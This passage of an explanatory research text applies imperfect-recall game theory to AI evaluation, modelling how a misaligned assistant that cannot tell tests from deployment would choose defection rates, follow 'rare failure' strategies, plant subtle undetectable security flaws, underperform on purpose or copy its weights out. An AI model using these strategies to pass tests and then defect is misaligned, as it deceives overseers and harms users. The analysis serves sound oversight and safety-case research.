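A CDT agent that complies with probability 2/3 in other episodes gains 2 by complying now if it is in the test and loses 3 if it is already deployed. Under thirding, the expected gain and loss are equal, as they were for the driver. Double halving assigns probability 2/3 to the test and 1/3 to deployment, so the expected gain is 4/3 and the expected loss is only 1. The agent therefore prefers to comply more often, and its policy is stable only when *p* is about 0.74.

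An EDT agent that uses double halving keeps every history at its original probability, because it is certain to take the test. It therefore maximises its ex ante payoff and picks 2/3. If it uses thirding instead, it maximises the LessWrong commenter's formula, which peaks at about 0.53.

| Way of judging actions | Belief rule | Probability of complying | Probability given to being deployed | Average payoff |
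|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Thirding | 0.67 | 40% | 1.33 |
| EDT | Double halving | 0.67 | 33% | 1.33 |
| EDT | Thirding | 0.53 | 35% | 1.28 |
| CDT | Double halving | 0.74 | 37% | 1.32 |

The successful pairs count each visit exactly once. An EDT agent already includes the effects of its choice at both visits when it values a history, so it overcounts if its beliefs also favour histories with two visits. A CDT agent considers the effects of its choice at only one visit, so its beliefs have to favour those histories to account for the other.

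Chen and colleagues credit Oesterheld and Conitzer with proving that EDT with double halving always permits the ex ante optimal policy, which matches Piccione and Rubinstein's result for CDT with thirding. The choice among the four combinations of decision theory and belief rule matters only under absentmindedness, when an information set can come up more than once on the same path. Otherwise, the two belief rules are equivalent, and so are CDT and EDT.

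### Bets that lose for certain

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers use Dutch books to test rules for forming beliefs. In Beauty's case, which rules pass the test depends on how she evaluates actions.

Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that loses her 15 on heads and wins her 15 on tails. At every waking he offers another that wins her 10 on heads and loses her 10 on tails. (Each bet includes a tiny bonus, so that she strictly prefers to accept.) If she accepts them all, she loses 5 either way, because on heads she loses 15 and wins 10, and on tails she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. A halfer who uses CDT accepts, because the second bet looks fair each time she considers it alone. A halfer who uses EDT refuses it, because she reasons that accepting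 now means accepting at both wakings if the coin landed tails, which gives her an even chance of winning 10 or losing 20.

Briggs constructed a reverse case that exploits thirders who use EDT. The Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and the waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. An EDT thirder assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and expects to win 5 twice if the coin landed tails, so she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0. She accepts it because of the bonus, and she also loses 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

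Briggs also proved that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are safe from Dutch books, because both accept the same bets. Each multiplies the payoff in each history by that history's probability and number of wakings, and accepts the bet if the total across histories is positive. The CDT thirder counts the wakings in her beliefs, while the EDT halfer counts them in the stakes. So an EDT halfer who says that heads has probability 1/2 bets as though it were 1/3. In *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, Rees concludes from such cases that rational action depends on betting odds rather than degrees of belief.

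The proof assumes that the agent is certain she bets the same way at all indistinguishable wakings, that accepting a bet tells her nothing about the coin, and that the bet has no effects beyond its payoff. It also assumes that the bookmaker does not mislead her about the arrangement. Halpern proposed a Dutch book against thirders in which the second bet is offered only on Monday, but if Beauty knew that, the offer would tell her the day, and she would turn it down. Hitchcock avoids this problem by having the bookmaker go to sleep and take the drug too, so that he knows no more than she does.

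EDT agents also need a limit on what they treat their choices as evidence for. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, describes a variant of the puzzle in which they are certain to lose whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires an agent's action to be evidence about what she would do with different but "symmetric" information, as well as with exactly the same information. This could apply to language models. For example, a model might see a request with its two answer options in either order, and reasonably expect to choose the same option regardless of the order. Briggs's proof and the result on ex ante optimality link only choices made at indistinguishable decision points, so they do not rule out a certain loss for an agent who also treats her choices as evidence about symmetric cases.

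Avoiding Dutch books requires less of an agent than acting well. Chen and colleagues, describing Oesterheld and Conitzer's classification, note that avoiding Dutch books requires less than time consistency, which means never wanting to revise the ex ante optimal plan while carrying it out.

### A permitted policy need not be a good one

The theorems guarantee that both successful pairs permit the best policy, but the pairs can also permit worse ones. In a chain of implications that Tewolde and colleagues credit to Oesterheld and Conitzer, every ex ante optimal policy passes the test for EDT with double halving, and every policy that passes that test also passes the one for CDT with thirding, but neither converse holds.

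They show this with a small game. The player chooses left, centre or right in one information set, which she may visit twice, and X or Y in another. She gets 5 for the sequence left, right, X and 1 for going right at once and then choosing Y. Every other path gives her 0. The best policy is to mix left and right equally and then choose X, which earns 5/4 on average. Going right and then choosing Y earns 1, and an EDT double halver would keep to it, since changing her choice in only one of the two information sets gains nothing. Choosing centre and planning to choose X later earns 0. A CDT thirder would still keep to this policy, because no single deviation wins the 5, but an EDT double halver would switch to the equal mixture.

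In this game, EDT with double halving goes wrong only because the agent fails to coordinate its choices at the two information sets. In a game with just one information set, such as a test that the agent cannot tell from deployment at all, every policy that EDT with double halving permits is optimal. CDT with thirding can go wrong even in such a game. For example, it permits a driver whose home is at the end of the motorway to always leave at the first exit.

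Cooper and colleagues give an example in which CDT with thirding permits the worst available policy. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must decide whether to keep quiet or testify against the other. Dorothea gets 3 if both keep quiet, 2 if both testify, 5 if only she testifies, and 0 if only Theodora does. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first time, and counts as quiet only if she keeps quiet both times. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and then followed the majority with probability 5/6. Under thirding, Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. CDT then permits three policies. Keeping quiet with probability 0.88 is the best available policy and earns about 2.19. Always testifying earns 2.08. Keeping quiet with probability 0.36 earns about 1.68, less than any other policy.

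This cannot happen in what Conitzer calls additive games, where each waking adds its own amount to the total. The expected payout in these games never multiplies a probability by itself, so a policy that no single deviation improves is also the best overall. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, found that a thirder who uses CDT maximises her ex ante payout in additive games, while a halfer sometimes does not. He is cautious about using success in games to decide what to believe. The testing game is not additive, because the agent's reward for defecting depends on having complied earlier.

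### What a stated probability reveals about behaviour

In the earlier example, an overseer runs one test before a deployment of 99 identical requests. If the agent gets 4 for each request on which it defects and 1 for each on which it complies, and nobody notices the defections, its ex ante payoff is 99 times the driver's, so the best policy is still to comply with probability 2/3. A CDT thirder thinks it 98.5% likely that it is deployed, but it still has reason to comply. Passing the test is worth 198 to it and complying with a customer loses it only 3, so at odds of 66 to 1 in favour of deployment, the expected gain from complying equals the expected loss. An EDT double halver puts the probability of deployment at 66% and chooses the same policy.

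Chen and colleagues state that, in general, if CDT with thirding permits only one policy, that policy is ex ante optimal and agents of both kinds will follow it. They use this to study a misaligned agent that they assume is one of the two kinds, without deciding which.

Agents can also hold nearly the same belief and act differently. In the game with a single deployment episode, the EDT thirder and the EDT double halver put the probability of deployment at 35% and 33%, yet one complies 53% of the time and the other 67%. An overseer therefore could not predict how often a model would defect just by asking it how likely it was to be in a test. The overseer would also need to know what the model stood to gain and how it turned beliefs into choices.

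The answer may even be misleading, because in this game, under a given belief rule, agents that comply more often think deployment is more likely. An agent that complies half the time assigns deployment a probability of 1/3 by thirding or 1/4 by double halving. An agent that always complies always gets past the test, so it assigns deployment a probability of 1/2 by either rule.

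## How hard is it to find the best policy under imperfect recall?

The driver's best policy can be found with a few lines of algebra because he chooses only one probability. An agent that receives many kinds of request must choose many, and the best value of each can depend on the others. Researchers measure how hard the general problem is by translating it into a question about polynomials.

### Games as polynomials

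A policy's expected payoff is a sum over the leaves of the game tree. Each leaf contributes its payoff multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions and chance events on the path to it. The payoffs and chance probabilities are fixed numbers, so the total is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, like the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*². Its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any path. An action probability is squared or raised to a higher power only under absentmindedness.

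The translation also works in reverse, from polynomials to games. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) sets up a one-to-one correspondence between these games and polynomials in several variables. Tewolde and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with 2*x*²*y* − 3*xyz*, where each variable lies between 0 and 1. The corresponding game has one information set for each variable, and the variable is the probability of going left there. A chance node picks one of the two terms with equal probability. If it picks 2*x*²*y*, the agent visits the *x* set twice and the *y* set once, and gets 4 if it goes left every time. If it picks −3*xyz*, the agent visits each set once and gets −6 if it goes left every time. Any move to the right gives 0. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each term half the time.

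*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) applies the same construction to a polynomial with a constant term. The constant term becomes a branch that ends before the agent makes any decision. The construction also works for information sets with three or more actions, as long as the probabilities in each set add up to 1. The possible probabilities for one set form a simplex, so the agent's policies form a product of simplices. Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is therefore as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial over a product of simplices.

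### A bad policy that no single deviation improves

Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 paper also gives a small game with three decision points on one path, all in the same information set. The agent gets 10 if it continues twice and then exits, 1 if it continues three times, and 0 if it exits earlier. This could describe a misaligned agent that faces two tests and is then deployed. If it complies with probability *c*, its expected payoff is

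10*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³ = 10*c*² − 9*c*³.

The slope is *c*(20 − 27*c*), which is zero at *c* = 0 and *c* = 20/27. The best policy is *c* = 20/27, about 0.74, which earns about 1.83. At *c* = 0 the agent always defects in the first test and earns 0, the lowest payoff of any policy.

Yet *c* = 0 is a CDT equilibrium, because complying just once takes the agent only to the second test, where it defects and still gets 0. For the same reason, always exiting is an equilibrium for a driver whose home is at the end of the motorway, even though that policy never gets the driver home.

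The polynomial has no term in *c* alone, so a small increase in *c* from zero adds almost nothing to the payoff. At *c* = 0.01, the payoff is about 0.001.

A policy is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point, or first-order optimum, if the payoff has no positive slope in any permitted direction of change. The best policy is always a KKT point, but so are some policies that are only locally optimal and some that are not even locally optimal. Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2023 that the KKT points of the ex ante payoff are exactly the CDT equilibria for an agent that uses thirding. This follows from the link between slopes and one-visit deviations in the driver's problem, and it allows standard optimisation software to search for equilibria.

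### What is hard and what is easy

With perfect recall, a computer can find a single player's best policy in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the game tree's size. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether any policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

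Tewolde and colleagues (2023) show that the problem remains NP-hard even for very restricted games. It is NP-hard with a single information set that offers many actions, even if no path has more than three steps. It is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, in trees four steps deep with two actions per information set. These are worst-case results. With one information set and two actions, as in the game above, the payoff depends on a single number and is easy to plot.

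Settling for an approximate answer doesn't generally make the problem easy. Tewolde and colleagues noted in 2024 that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is still NP-complete to tell whether some policy reaches a target payoff or every policy falls short of it by at least 0.1. Finding an exact answer is even harder, because the best probabilities may be irrational numbers, which can't be written out in full as decimals.

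CDT equilibria are easier to find. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a policy a small step in the direction that raises its payoff fastest, finds an approximate one in polynomial time if the required precision is moderate. If the permitted error may be exponentially small in the size of the game, the problem is CLS-complete. Problems in CLS (continuous local search) always have a solution that can be approached by gradual improvement, though this may take an enormous number of steps. The 2023 proof that the problem is in CLS required a lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set it reaches at all. The 2024 paper removed this condition by measuring every gain in expectation before play begins, so that gains at rarely visited information sets count for little.

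Checking whether a policy is a CDT equilibrium is also easy, since one only has to try each action at each information set. But deciding whether any CDT equilibrium reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, because the best such equilibrium is also the best policy overall.

If the payoff function were concave, meaning its slope never increases along any straight line, every CDT equilibrium would be optimal. However, *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) reports that verifying concavity is hard in general for games with imperfect recall.

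### Adding an opponent

A single player always has a best policy, even if it is hard to find. With an opponent, there may be no Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. The forgetful penalty taker and the goalkeeper have no such equilibrium if both use behaviour strategies. If she favours one side, he jumps that way, so in any equilibrium both would have to choose each side equally often. But then her two random picks would often disagree, and she would earn 1 instead of 0 by choosing left both times, to which the goalkeeper would respond by jumping left.

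Whoever settles on a strategy first is at a disadvantage. If the penalty taker does, she can guarantee herself at most 0, and if the goalkeeper does, he can't hold her below 1. A zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium only if these two values are equal, so this game has none.

Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2024 that even deciding whether an imperfect-recall game has a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe the hardest problems in this class would remain hard for a machine that could answer every NP question instantly. The result holds for games between two opponents, without absentmindedness and at moderate precision.

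CDT equilibria exist in every such game, with any number of players. Finding one to high precision is PPAD-complete, which makes it about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in many ordinary games. EDT equilibria, in which no player would gain by changing their behaviour throughout an information set, may not exist if an absentminded player has an opponent.

### Forgetting that does little harm

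Some kinds of forgetting leave the problem easy for a single player. If her game has A-loss recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time. In such a game, whenever she can't tell two histories apart, it is because she remembers making an earlier decision but has forgotten which action she chose. The penalty taker forgets in this way. Ann doesn't when she looks at a card and later forgets its colour, because she has forgotten a chance outcome rather than her own action.

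Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games*, extended this class by reordering decisions. In their example, someone rolls a die, and then Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin. They win if their sides match after an even roll or differ after an odd one. Alice knows something about the roll, while Bob sees nothing. Treated as one player, the team knows something at Alice's turn that it has forgotten by Bob's, so the game lacks A-loss recall. But since Bob sees nothing, he can choose first instead. Then the team has forgotten only Bob's choice at Alice's turn, so the game has A-loss recall. The payoff polynomial stays the same because probabilities can be multiplied in any order.

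An algorithm can quickly tell whether such a reordering exists. For example, none exists if Bob sees Alice's coin before he chooses. Gimbert and colleagues proved that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall, but the equivalent may be exponentially larger, so the NP-hard cases stay hard. These results don't cover an agent that receives identical requests in testing and in deployment, because such an agent is absentminded.

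### Solving larger games in practice

We can't infer from worst-case results how algorithms perform on typical problems. In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for single-player games with imperfect recall. It contains 61 problems, whose game trees range from fewer than 100 nodes to 23 million. Twenty-three are versions of the blood-donor problem, in which the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable people. Another 18 are random trees with random payoffs.

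The other 20 are simulation problems, in which an overseer tests an agent before deciding whether to deploy it. The overseer is a chance node, so it tests with fixed probabilities whatever the agent's policy. If the agent misbehaves in any test, it gets a fixed payoff, normally 0, and the game ends. Larger versions have several scenarios and several rounds of deployment, so an agent may behave well in every episode of one scenario so that it can misbehave in another.

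In the simplest example, the overseer runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and a deployed agent gets 10 for defecting and 1 for complying. If the agent complies with probability *c*, it has no test to pass with probability 0.2, one with probability 0.16 and two with probability 0.64. Its payoff is therefore

(0.2 + 0.16*c* + 0.64*c*²)(10 − 9*c*).

The best policy is to comply about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43. Always defecting earns 2, and this trap is harder to escape than the one in the earlier game. There, raising *c* slightly improved the payoff a little, but here raising *c* from 0 lowers the payoff until *c* reaches about 0.02. Gradient ascent with small steps would therefore end at *c* = 0 if it started below that point, which would happen about one time in fifty with a random starting value.

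Tewolde and colleagues compared eight algorithms on the benchmark. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, searches until it finds a policy and proves that it is the best. The other seven search only for CDT equilibria. Three of them are forms of gradient ascent, including AMSGrad, which adjusts its step size during the search. The other four belong to the regret matching family, which researchers had used mainly for games such as poker.

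Regret matching does not require choosing a step size. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy, and it plays the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. The variant RM+ also resets negative totals to zero after every round. In the game with payoff 10*c*² − 9*c*³, if RM+ starts at *c* = 0.5, it jumps to 1, falls to 0.19, and then moves through 0.38, 0.55 and 0.68 to 0.74, which is almost exactly the optimum.

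| Algorithm | Converged | Reached the highest value found by any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching (RM) | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive RM | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

The convergence figures are not directly comparable, because Gurobi counted as converged only if it proved a policy optimal, while the other methods had to come very close to a CDT equilibrium, usually within four hours. AMSGrad converged most often, but Tewolde and colleagues used the best of 27 combinations of settings for it on each problem. RM+ needed no such tuning and had the best average rank for speed. On the largest simulation problem, with four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes, compared with 21 for AMSGrad and 45 for plain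 gradient descent.

On each simulation problem, all seven equilibrium-seeking algorithms reached the same value, which was optimal in the eight cases where Gurobi finished. They did less well on the random problems. On one with about 7,000 nodes, they typically reached 0.49 or 0.50, while the optimum was 0.53.

Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) that RM+ reaches an approximate KKT point in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Plain regret matching can stall for exponentially many steps while a good action's cumulative regret climbs back from a large negative value. RM+ avoids this by resetting negative totals to zero.

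These guarantees only cover reaching an equilibrium, which may have a low payoff. In an appendix, Tewolde and colleagues construct payoff functions on which all their equilibrium-seeking algorithms do badly from most starting points. With one choice of settings, about 95% of random starts lead to a payoff of 0.1, although 8.1 is possible. On other functions, only one family of algorithms fails. If the payoff is 16*x*²(1 − *x*)², the best policy is *x* = 1/2, which earns 1. Regret matching overshoots to 0 or 1 on its first step and stays there with a payoff of 0, while gradient descent finds the optimum if it starts close enough.

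### What this suggests about trained models

Developers also train language models by following gradients. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If this worked like gradient ascent on a game tree, training would tend to settle at a CDT equilibrium, which need not be the best policy. Which equilibrium it reached would depend partly on the starting point. This would be true even if the model never reasoned explicitly about decisions.

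This is an inference, and training a language model differs from solving a small game tree. The benchmark's algorithms set a separate probability for every action at every information set, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one request can change its behaviour on others. Training also starts from a model already trained on text rather than from a random point. The model's developers also choose the reward it is trained on, which may have little to do with the payoffs an analyst assigns to a misaligned agent.

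Traps could be worse for reinforcement learning, which estimates slopes from sampled episodes, than for the benchmark's algorithms, which calculate them exactly. In the game with two tests, an agent that complies 1% of the time passes both tests about once in 10,000 attempts. In a thousand attempts, it would probably never receive the payoff of 10, so training would have nothing to reinforce.

An overseer who assumes that a misaligned agent plays its best policy may therefore prepare for the wrong behaviour. This mistake is not always dangerous, because a trapped policy is poor by the agent's standards rather than the overseer's. With two certain tests, an agent playing its best policy passes both and then defects 14% of the time, while the trapped agent always fails the first test and so never gets to defect in deployment. When each test happens with probability 4/5, the trapped agent defects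 in deployment whenever the overseer skips testing, which is 20% of the time, compared with 22% under the best policy.

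## What can a test show if the agent cannot tell it from deployment?

Most of the testing games so far had only one or two tests. A real developer would run far more and would want to know what it could conclude if the agent passed them all. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a company that has built a coding assistant for the public, for confidential government work and for training future AI systems. The company worries that the assistant will write code with security holes, by mistake or on purpose. It runs 1,000 tests and, if it finds no holes, deploys the assistant for 10,000 real requests.

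The assistant complies by writing secure code and defects by writing vulnerable code. An aligned assistant always complies, while a misaligned one prefers to defect once deployed. Before the tests, the company considers the two types equally likely.

### The argument from a clean record

If the company releases the assistant because it passed the test, the company is relying on a simple safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and high-rise builders have since adopted them. A safety case is evaluation-based if its evidence comes mainly from testing the system.

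Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketch how a developer could argue that its system will not cause a catastrophe by scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals). They split the risk into three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will scheme if it can, and that it will cause an unacceptable outcome if it does. Developers have mostly argued that their systems are incapable of serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that such arguments will eventually fail, because systems will cross dangerous capability thresholds if they keep improving.

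The coding company's argument concerns the second probability. Its assistant may well be able to plant security holes, but the company infers from the tests that it won't. Balesni and colleagues call this "alignment via evaluation" and accept it only as support for other arguments. To estimate the second probability, the company has to specify how a misaligned assistant would behave during the tests.

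### Fixed failure rates and recognisable tests

Suppose first that a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of requests, at random, whatever the circumstances. It passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, while an aligned assistant always passes. A pass therefore lowers the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. If the company did deploy a misaligned assistant, it would get about 100 flawed programs.

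These odds depend heavily on the failure rate, which the company doesn't know. An assistant that defects on 0.1% of requests passes 37% of the time, so a pass would only lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to 27%.

A strategic assistant that recognises tests has no fixed failure rate. It complies in all 1,000 tests and then defects on all 10,000 real requests, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars switched to a low-emission mode when they detected an emissions test. Aligned and misaligned assistants both pass every test, so the probability of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests the company runs. A pass still shows that the assistant *can* write secure code, which helps if the company is worried about incompetence. But a poor result would not prove that the assistant lacks an ability, because a strategic system may underperform on purpose.

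### An agent that cannot tell

Now suppose the company makes testing and deployment indistinguishable. It could do this by building fully realistic tests, or by restricting deployment to the kinds of request it has tested. The assistant then complies with the same probability *c* in every episode, and a misaligned assistant picks the *c* that serves it best.

The assistant gets 0 if the company doesn't deploy it. Once deployed, it gets 1 each time it defects and *u* each time it complies, where *u* is less than 1. With *N* tests and *M* real requests, its expected payoff is the probability of passing multiplied by the value of being deployed:

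*c*ᴺ × *M*[(1 − *c*) + *uc*] = *M*[*c*ᴺ − (1 − *u*)*c*ᴺ⁺¹].

The slope of this expression is *Mc*ᴺ⁻¹[*N* − (*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)*c*]. It is positive for small *c* and falls to zero at

*c* = *N*/((*N* + 1)(1 − *u*)).

If this exceeds 1, the assistant does best by always complying. The absent-minded driver is the case with one test, one real request and *u* = 1/4, and the formula again gives 2/3. As before, the number of real requests does not affect the best policy.

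The simplest case is *u* = 0, where the assistant doesn't care whether it is deployed and complying or never deployed. With 1,000 tests, it complies with probability 1,000/1,001, so it defects about once in a thousand episodes. It passes every test with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it passes, it then defects about ten times in 10,000 requests.

| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing all tests | Probability of misalignment after a pass | Flawed programs if deployed |
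|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on 1% of requests | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |
| Cannot tell, *u* = 0 | 37% | 27% | 10 |

The assistant that can't tell tests from deployment is thus much more likely to pass than the one with a fixed 1% failure rate, so a pass is much weaker evidence of good intentions. But once deployed, it does a thousandth as much harm as an assistant that recognises tests. The tests therefore both catch misaligned assistants and reduce the harm they do, as the single test did in the driver's game.

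### What more tests achieve

Kovařík and colleagues give numbers only for *u* = 0, but their formula also covers other values. The effect of adding tests depends on whether *u* is negative, zero or positive. The table gives the chance that a misaligned assistant passes, followed by the average number of times it defects in 10,000 requests if it passes.

| Payoff for complying | 10 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
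|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = −0.01 | 35%, then 999 | 14%, then 197 | 0.002%, then 109 |
| *u* = 0 | 39%, then 909 | 37%, then 99 | 37%, then 10 |
| *u* = 0.01 | 43%, then 817 | 100%, then 0 | 100%, then 0 |

If *u* is negative, the assistant would rather not be deployed than be deployed and comply. It therefore keeps defecting at a substantial rate however many tests there are, and its chance of passing goes to zero as the number of tests grows. With *u* = −0.01 and 1,000 tests, it defects on about 1.1% of requests, so the company would be roughly right to assume a fixed rate of 1%.

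If *u* is zero, a misaligned assistant's chance of passing approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *N* grows. The assistant defects once in *N* + 1 episodes, so a set of tests contains about one defection on average, whatever its size. Doubling the number of tests from 1,000 to 2,000 halves the harm once deployed, but catches no more misaligned assistants. A pass lowers the odds of misalignment by at most a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.

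If *u* is at least 1/(*N* + 1), the assistant always complies, because it values deployment too much to risk failing a test. For *u* = 0.01, this happens with 99 tests or more. As the number of tests increases toward 99, the chance of catching the assistant rises to a peak of 58% at six or seven tests, then falls to zero. A company that ran 1,000 tests would learn nothing about this assistant's intentions, but it would get secure code as long as the assistant couldn't tell that testing was over.

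With 1,000 tests, an assistant with *u* = −0.01 almost always fails and one with *u* = 0.01 always passes, yet no company could measure an AI system's payoffs well enough to tell the two apart. The expected harm is less sensitive to *u*. If assistants that fail count as doing no harm, a misaligned assistant writes *Mc*ᴺ(1 − *c*) flawed programs for customers on average. This average is largest at *c* = *N*/(*N* + 1), the policy chosen when *u* = 0, where it is about 3.7 in the coding example. That maximum applies whether or not the assistant chose *c* strategically.

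This limit also holds when requests differ, as long as the company draws its tests at random from the same pool as the real requests. An assistant could follow a rule such as "defect only when the code handles passwords", but it would meet such requests as often in testing as in deployment. Its overall defection rate would be the same in both, so the same calculation would apply.

### When one flaw is enough

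The payoffs in the coding example count every flawed program equally, so ten are ten times as bad as one. But Balesni and colleagues point out that a short sequence of actions might be enough for a catastrophe, such as a system copying its own weights to a server outside the company. They also describe a "rare failure" strategy, in which a scheming system takes good opportunities only occasionally, perhaps once in 10,000. Such a system may never take one in testing, but it probably will eventually in deployment, which lasts longer.

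In the coding example, an assistant that defects on average once in 10,000 requests has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. It then has a 63% chance of defecting at least once in deployment.

An assistant that needs to defect only once in deployment can do even better. Its chance of passing and then defecting at least once is *c*ᴺ(1 − *c*ᴹ), which is largest when *c*ᴹ = *N*/(*N* + *M*). With 1,000 tests and 10,000 real requests, the best rate is about one defection in 4,200 episodes. The assistant then passes with probability 79% and, if it passes, defects at least once with probability 91%, so its overall chance of success is 72%.

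The number of tests needed now depends heavily on the length of deployment. To keep the assistant's chance of success below 5%, the company would need about 70,000 tests for its 10,000 real requests. It could also review the system about every thousand requests, but only if it could detect a flaw in time to prevent the damage.

### Harm that the overseer cannot see

So far we have assumed that the company notices every security hole in the tests. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding a third action, *pretend*, which stands for whatever benefits a misaligned agent most without any risk of detection. For example, the assistant might write a hole too subtle for the testers to find. They assume that pretending is worth less to the agent than defecting openly but more than complying. Pretending and complying look the same to the company, so a misaligned assistant has no reason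 to comply and always either pretends or defects.

The same formula, with the payoff for pretending in place of *u*, then gives the best probability of pretending. Suppose a hidden flaw is worth a tenth as much to the assistant as an obvious one. With nine or more tests, the assistant pretends every time, so it always passes and plants 10,000 hidden flaws, which are worth as much to it as 1,000 obvious ones. If it could only comply (with *u* = 0) or defect openly, 1,000 tests would limit its average payoff to 3.7.

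Tests that catch only obvious flaws therefore push a strategic agent towards subtle ones. After the ninth test, adding more of the same kind makes no difference. The company would do better to inspect each program more closely, which could expose some of the hidden flaws and reduce what the assistant gains by pretending.

Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem. If an aligned assistant writes a flawed program once in a thousand requests, it passes the 1,000 tests only 37% of the time, the same as a misaligned assistant with *u* = 0. A pass then leaves the probability of misalignment at 50%, and the company rejects most of its aligned assistants. The company could tolerate a few flaws in testing, but a misaligned assistant could then defect more often.

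### What the safety case has to establish

These calculations show that, to support its argument, the company has to establish that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real requests, that the testers recognise the harms that matter, and that the harm from the few defections that get through is tolerable. The company also needs some idea of how likely misalignment was before testing.

Balesni and colleagues reach some of the same conclusions without a formal model. They write that it's not enough for a developer to show that its system can't identify honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. A scheming system might follow a rare-failure strategy, or it might believe that an opportunity is real but decide that it isn't worth the risk. A company that tested its assistant only on requests where a security hole would gain the assistant little might learn nothing about how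 the assistant would behave when more was at stake. Balesni and colleagues recommend monitoring the system's reasoning for signs that it is only pretending to be aligned.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally to safety cases that rely on a developer finding nothing wrong with a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because planes don't crash when tested. In the coding example, evidence about how the company trained the assistant would affect the probability of misalignment before testing. If that probability were 1% rather than 50%, a pass by an assistant that can't recognise tests (with *u* = 0) would lower it to 0.4% rather than 27%, and most of the company's confidence would come from how it had built the assistant.

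AI companies have begun to adopt safety cases, though not yet to the standard of older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and they advise developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold makes sense because a pass is much weaker evidence if the assistant recognises tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) said that the company could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it also isolates and monitors its models.

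OpenAI has also asked outsiders to examine its evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that Apollo Research, which studies scheming, will assess. One is that strong evaluations do not lead the models to subvert their developers' intentions, which is a version of the coding company's argument. Another is that the models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Evidence for that claim comes from real work, so it doesn't require realistic tests, but someone must still be able to recognise an attempt. The other two concern what training rewarded and whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

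Kovařík and colleagues warn against treating results about their model as facts about real systems. For example, a company in the model can make the harm from a misaligned AI as small as it likes by running enough tests. This would not hold in reality if the AI could do harm that nobody detects, or if it sometimes received a clue that proved it was in deployment. The model's coding company also always follows its testing rule, whereas a real one might be tempted to release a promising product early.

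A test that is realistic enough for one system may not be realistic enough for its successor. The informal post *evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, by one of the researchers behind the coding example, argues that more intelligent agents respond to more features of their situation. A tester has to reproduce every feature the agent attends to, and the researcher expects this to become prohibitively difficult as AI systems improve.

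## Can an overseer use forgetting to screen out or restrain a misaligned agent?

The coding company kept to a fixed rule, running 1,000 tests and deploying the assistant only if it passed them all. Chen and colleagues let the overseer choose how many tests to run and how good a test record to require. They also ask what happens if the agent doubts that the overseer will keep to her own rule.

### The deceptive alignment game

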